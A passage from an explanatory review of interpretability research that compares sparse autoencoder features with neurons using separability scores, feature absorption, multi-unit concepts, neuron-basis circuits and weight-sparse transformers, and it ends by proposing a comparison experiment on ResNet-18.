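Interest in applying this method to language models grew in 2023 with two papers, *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by Cunningham and colleagues. Researchers hoped each feature would have one meaning. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, they could extract features from networks with billions of parameters.

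Fereidouni and colleagues compared two such autoencoders with Gemma-2-2B, the network they were trained on. In the network, about 38% of highly active units were common to all four parts of speech. The share was about 18% in the autoencoder with about 16,000 features, and lower still in the one with about 65,000.

They also computed a separability score. For each unit, they took the distribution of its activations for each of k concepts and calculated

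separability = √(JSD ÷ log₂ k)

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the separate distributions. The score is 0 when a unit's activations look the same for every concept and 1 when they never overlap. The table gives the average over all units:

| Concepts | Original network | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
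| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The autoencoders score higher everywhere, but some of the gain may come from how rarely their features fire. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit a score of 1 whenever all its activations belong to one concept, so a feature that fired on only one token in the dataset would get a perfect score. Even without this rule, distributions estimated from a few activations tend to look different by chance. Shuffling the concept labels and recomputing the score would show how large this effect is.

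The original network's units in this table are the numbers passed between its layers. The table is therefore good evidence that autoencoder features separate concepts better than those numbers do, but much weaker evidence about neurons.

Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove one concept from the network while preserving the others. They scored each attempt by taking the drop in accuracy or confidence for the target concept and subtracting the average drop for the rest. The autoencoders did better than the original network in only 19 of 40 comparisons when they set the most relevant units to zero, but in 38 of 40 when they weakened each activation according to how likely it was to have come from the target concept.

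The results suggest that autoencoder features also mix concepts, but in a way that makes their different uses easier to tell apart. If each feature stood for one concept, switching it off should have removed that concept cleanly, and the gentler method would have made little difference.

### Autoencoder features that match no label

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked how closely autoencoder features match human concepts. They treated a concept as a set of inputs, such as all tokens that start with "b". For each letter, they looked for the most selective feature that fires on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter, using 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and 168,964 tokens. This feature closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases.

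Most of the features were too broad. The "b" feature also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues think such features respond to something like a letter near the start of the token. Their breadth wasn't obvious from a sample. A rule describing the "b" feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 over the whole vocabulary was 0.55.

Some autoencoder features also fail to activate on tokens that fit their description. In one autoencoder, the feature for "s" near the start of a token did not activate on 682 tokens that begin with "s", and 306 of these activated a feature for the fragment "st" instead. Researchers call this absorption. A compositional explanation of the "s" feature would need an exclusion, roughly "starts with s AND NOT starts with st", and probably several more for the other tokens it misses. So an autoencoder feature, like a neuron, can need a long formula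 even if it has no unrelated meanings.

Barez and colleagues list absorption among the known failures of autoencoders, along with duplicate features and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Because retraining can change the features, the number of concepts per feature may describe only one of many dictionaries that fit the same network, whereas the trained network has only one set of neurons.

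Zhang and colleagues treat the set of inputs that activates a unit as a concept in itself, so whether the unit is polysemantic depends on the vocabulary people compare it with. They cite Cammarata's *Neural networks are already clean* (2026), which argues that neurons that seem polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern. Mu and Andreas's detector for vertical rails is a good example. But every neuron would have exactly one meaning by definition unless there were an independent test of what counts as a pattern, such as whether a person can use it to predict the neuron's response to new inputs.

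### Concepts that need several units

Zhang and colleagues also prove when a single unit can match a concept exactly. A ReLU unit fires on one side of a flat boundary in the space of its inputs, so it can match a concept only if such a boundary can separate all the concept's examples from everything else. If other inputs surround the concept, several units can still pick it out together, because each excludes the inputs on one side and only the concept activates them all.

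In an invented dataset with two dimensions, one autoencoder feature matched a surrounded concept with an F1 of 0.405. Requiring seven features to fire together raised the F1 to 0.887. Five features raised the F1 for photographs of tench, a fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. The gain for one-star reviews was much smaller, from 0.541 to 0.590 with three features.

The researchers tested 15 concepts in real images and text. In ReLU autoencoders, 13 of them scored best with more than one feature. With Top-K autoencoders included, 12 of the 15 scored best overall with a single Top-K feature. A Top-K feature fires only if its score ranks among the k highest, so competition from other features can give its activation region a more complicated shape than one flat boundary allows.

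An ordinary ReLU neuron also has a flat boundary in the space of the previous layer's activations. A neuron that responds to a puzzling mixture of inputs may therefore form one side of a concept's boundary, with other neurons forming the rest. Combining neurons also allows many more concepts. A layer of 512 neurons has 131,328 possible sets of one or two neurons, although Zhang and colleagues note that different sets don't always fire on different inputs.

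This helps explain how a network can work well even though its neurons fit labels poorly. It also means the number of concepts in a neuron's formula is a poor guide to how useful the neuron is.

### Circuits made of neurons

Another way to compare units is to count how many are needed to reproduce what a network does. A circuit is a set of units and their connections that carries out a task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built circuits in Llama 3.1 8B for choosing the right verb form, such as "are" after "the parents". They used four kinds of sentence, with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs for each.

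The procedure is:

1. Estimate how much each unit contributes to the network's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one.
2. Keep the units with the largest contributions as the circuit.
3. Replace every other unit's activation with its average, and measure how much of the preference remains.

They call the result faithfulness:

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit intact − preference with every unit averaged) ÷ (preference in the full network − preference with every unit averaged)

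A perfect circuit scores 1. The researchers also average out the circuit and leave everything else alone, which should give a ratio of 0.

Earlier studies found that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. But those studies usually treated the output of a fully connected block as the neurons, after a further multiplication had mixed the activations together. When Arora and colleagues used the activations just after the nonlinear function, the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. A better way of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. About 200 neurons, counted once for each position in the sentence where they appear, then gave nearly perfect results in both tests.

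The hundredfold difference between two things that papers call neurons is far larger than most differences between neurons and autoencoder features. It supports the argument that the nonlinearity makes neurons special, and is a good reason to be careful with studies that compare autoencoders only with the numbers passed between layers.

The comparison was fairly generous to autoencoders. An autoencoder never reconstructs activations perfectly, and Arora and colleagues included the reconstruction error as a unit in the circuit when its contribution was large enough. A circuit made of neurons has no reconstruction error, because the neurons are part of the network.

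In a case study, the chat version of the same model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. This takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method found 257 neurons with large contributions, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for "state". Suppressing the Texas group, for example, led the model to name the capitals of other states.

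Changing the activation of one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of 50 questions of this kind. This is stronger evidence about a single neuron than Mu and Andreas's igloo test, because the researchers changed only that neuron.

But neither experiment measures how many meanings a neuron has. All the questions have the same form, so any unrelated meanings would rarely come up. Gurnee and colleagues' neuron for "prime factors" would also look like a detector for one phrase if researchers tested it only on sentences about arithmetic. Neurons can therefore be good units for tracing one task even if they are highly polysemantic across all text.

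The circuits are also still hard to interpret. The 23 neurons are only 9% of the 257, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In the verb task, they started from the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach faithfulness above 80%.

### Training networks to have cleaner neurons

Researchers can also change the network instead of the unit of analysis. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely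 to spread a concept over many neurons.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they replaced everything else with its average. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

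The circuit for quotation marks needs only 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer produces two signals. One is positive after either kind of opening mark, and the other is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. A later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to choose the matching closing mark.

The second signal would be awkward for the methods that count concepts, because it could count as one concept (the type of quotation mark) or two (one for each sign). A mask that kept only the strongest positive activations would show only double quotation marks.

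Another circuit uses the size of an activation to track how deeply one list is nested inside another. Reducing that activation to on or off would lose most of this information. Gao and colleagues worked out that the activation should shrink in longer lists, because the circuit averages over all the preceding text. As they predicted, the model closed long nested lists incorrectly. A description that predicts a new failure is more convincing than one that fits known examples well.

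Even in these networks, only some nodes had exactly one meaning when Gao and colleagues checked them on the full range of training text. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. They suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful to the network, or that wider models might remove it.

These models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones with similar abilities, and Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

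The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results on tasks in ordinary English. But it argues that the pruning can produce misleading circuits, since a small circuit can get the right answers in a different way from the full network. The same concern applies to any method that rewards small circuits, so the 16-fold reduction may overstate how much simpler the full computation has become.

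If sparse training does make neurons encode fewer concepts, the number of concepts per neuron depends on how the network is trained. A plateau near ten in one ordinary scene classifier would then not be a reason to expect the same number in a network trained under different constraints.

### The curve that would settle more

None of these studies uses Mu and Andreas's labels and score to plot fit against formula length for autoencoder features or learned directions. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they fix a concept and add features, rather than fixing a feature and lengthening its formula. Fong and Vedaldi did the same with neurons.

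The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher would train an autoencoder on the last convolutional layer of the same ResNet-18, then run the same search on its features, on the original neurons and on random directions. The results could point in quite different directions:

| Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder features fit much better than neurons and stop improving after two or three concepts | The neurons mix things that the labels can describe separately, so they are the poorer unit for this purpose |
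| Autoencoder features also level off near an IoU of 0.1 at about ten concepts | The labels, photographs or masks set the limit, and the plateau is no argument against neurons |
| Autoencoder features fit worse and keep improving | The features are finer than the labels, or respond to things the labels leave out |
| Random directions give the same curve as neurons | The figure of ten describes the layer and the labels, and choosing neurons makes no difference |

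The last result seems unlikely for single labels, because many concepts lost their detector when Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's representation. The gap could be smaller for explanations with ten concepts, because the search has far more formulas to choose from and can find one that fits almost anything a little.

Many autoencoder features are probably active on far less than 0.5% of pixels, so the usual rule would have to fill their masks with pixels where the activation is zero. Using only the active pixels would cap the IoU at a very low level. For example, a feature active on 0.1% of pixels could score at most 0.02 against a concept that covers 5%. A fair comparison would leave out features that are too rarely active, give every remaining unit a mask of the same size, and compute the scores on new photographs.

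The researcher would also have to decide which features to average over, since an autoencoder could have tens of thousands, compared with 512 neurons. Picking the 512 that fit best would favour the autoencoder, while a plain average would give a feature that almost never fires the same weight as one the network uses constantly. A reasonable compromise would be to weight each unit by how much the network's accuracy drops without it, since the same measure works for neurons.
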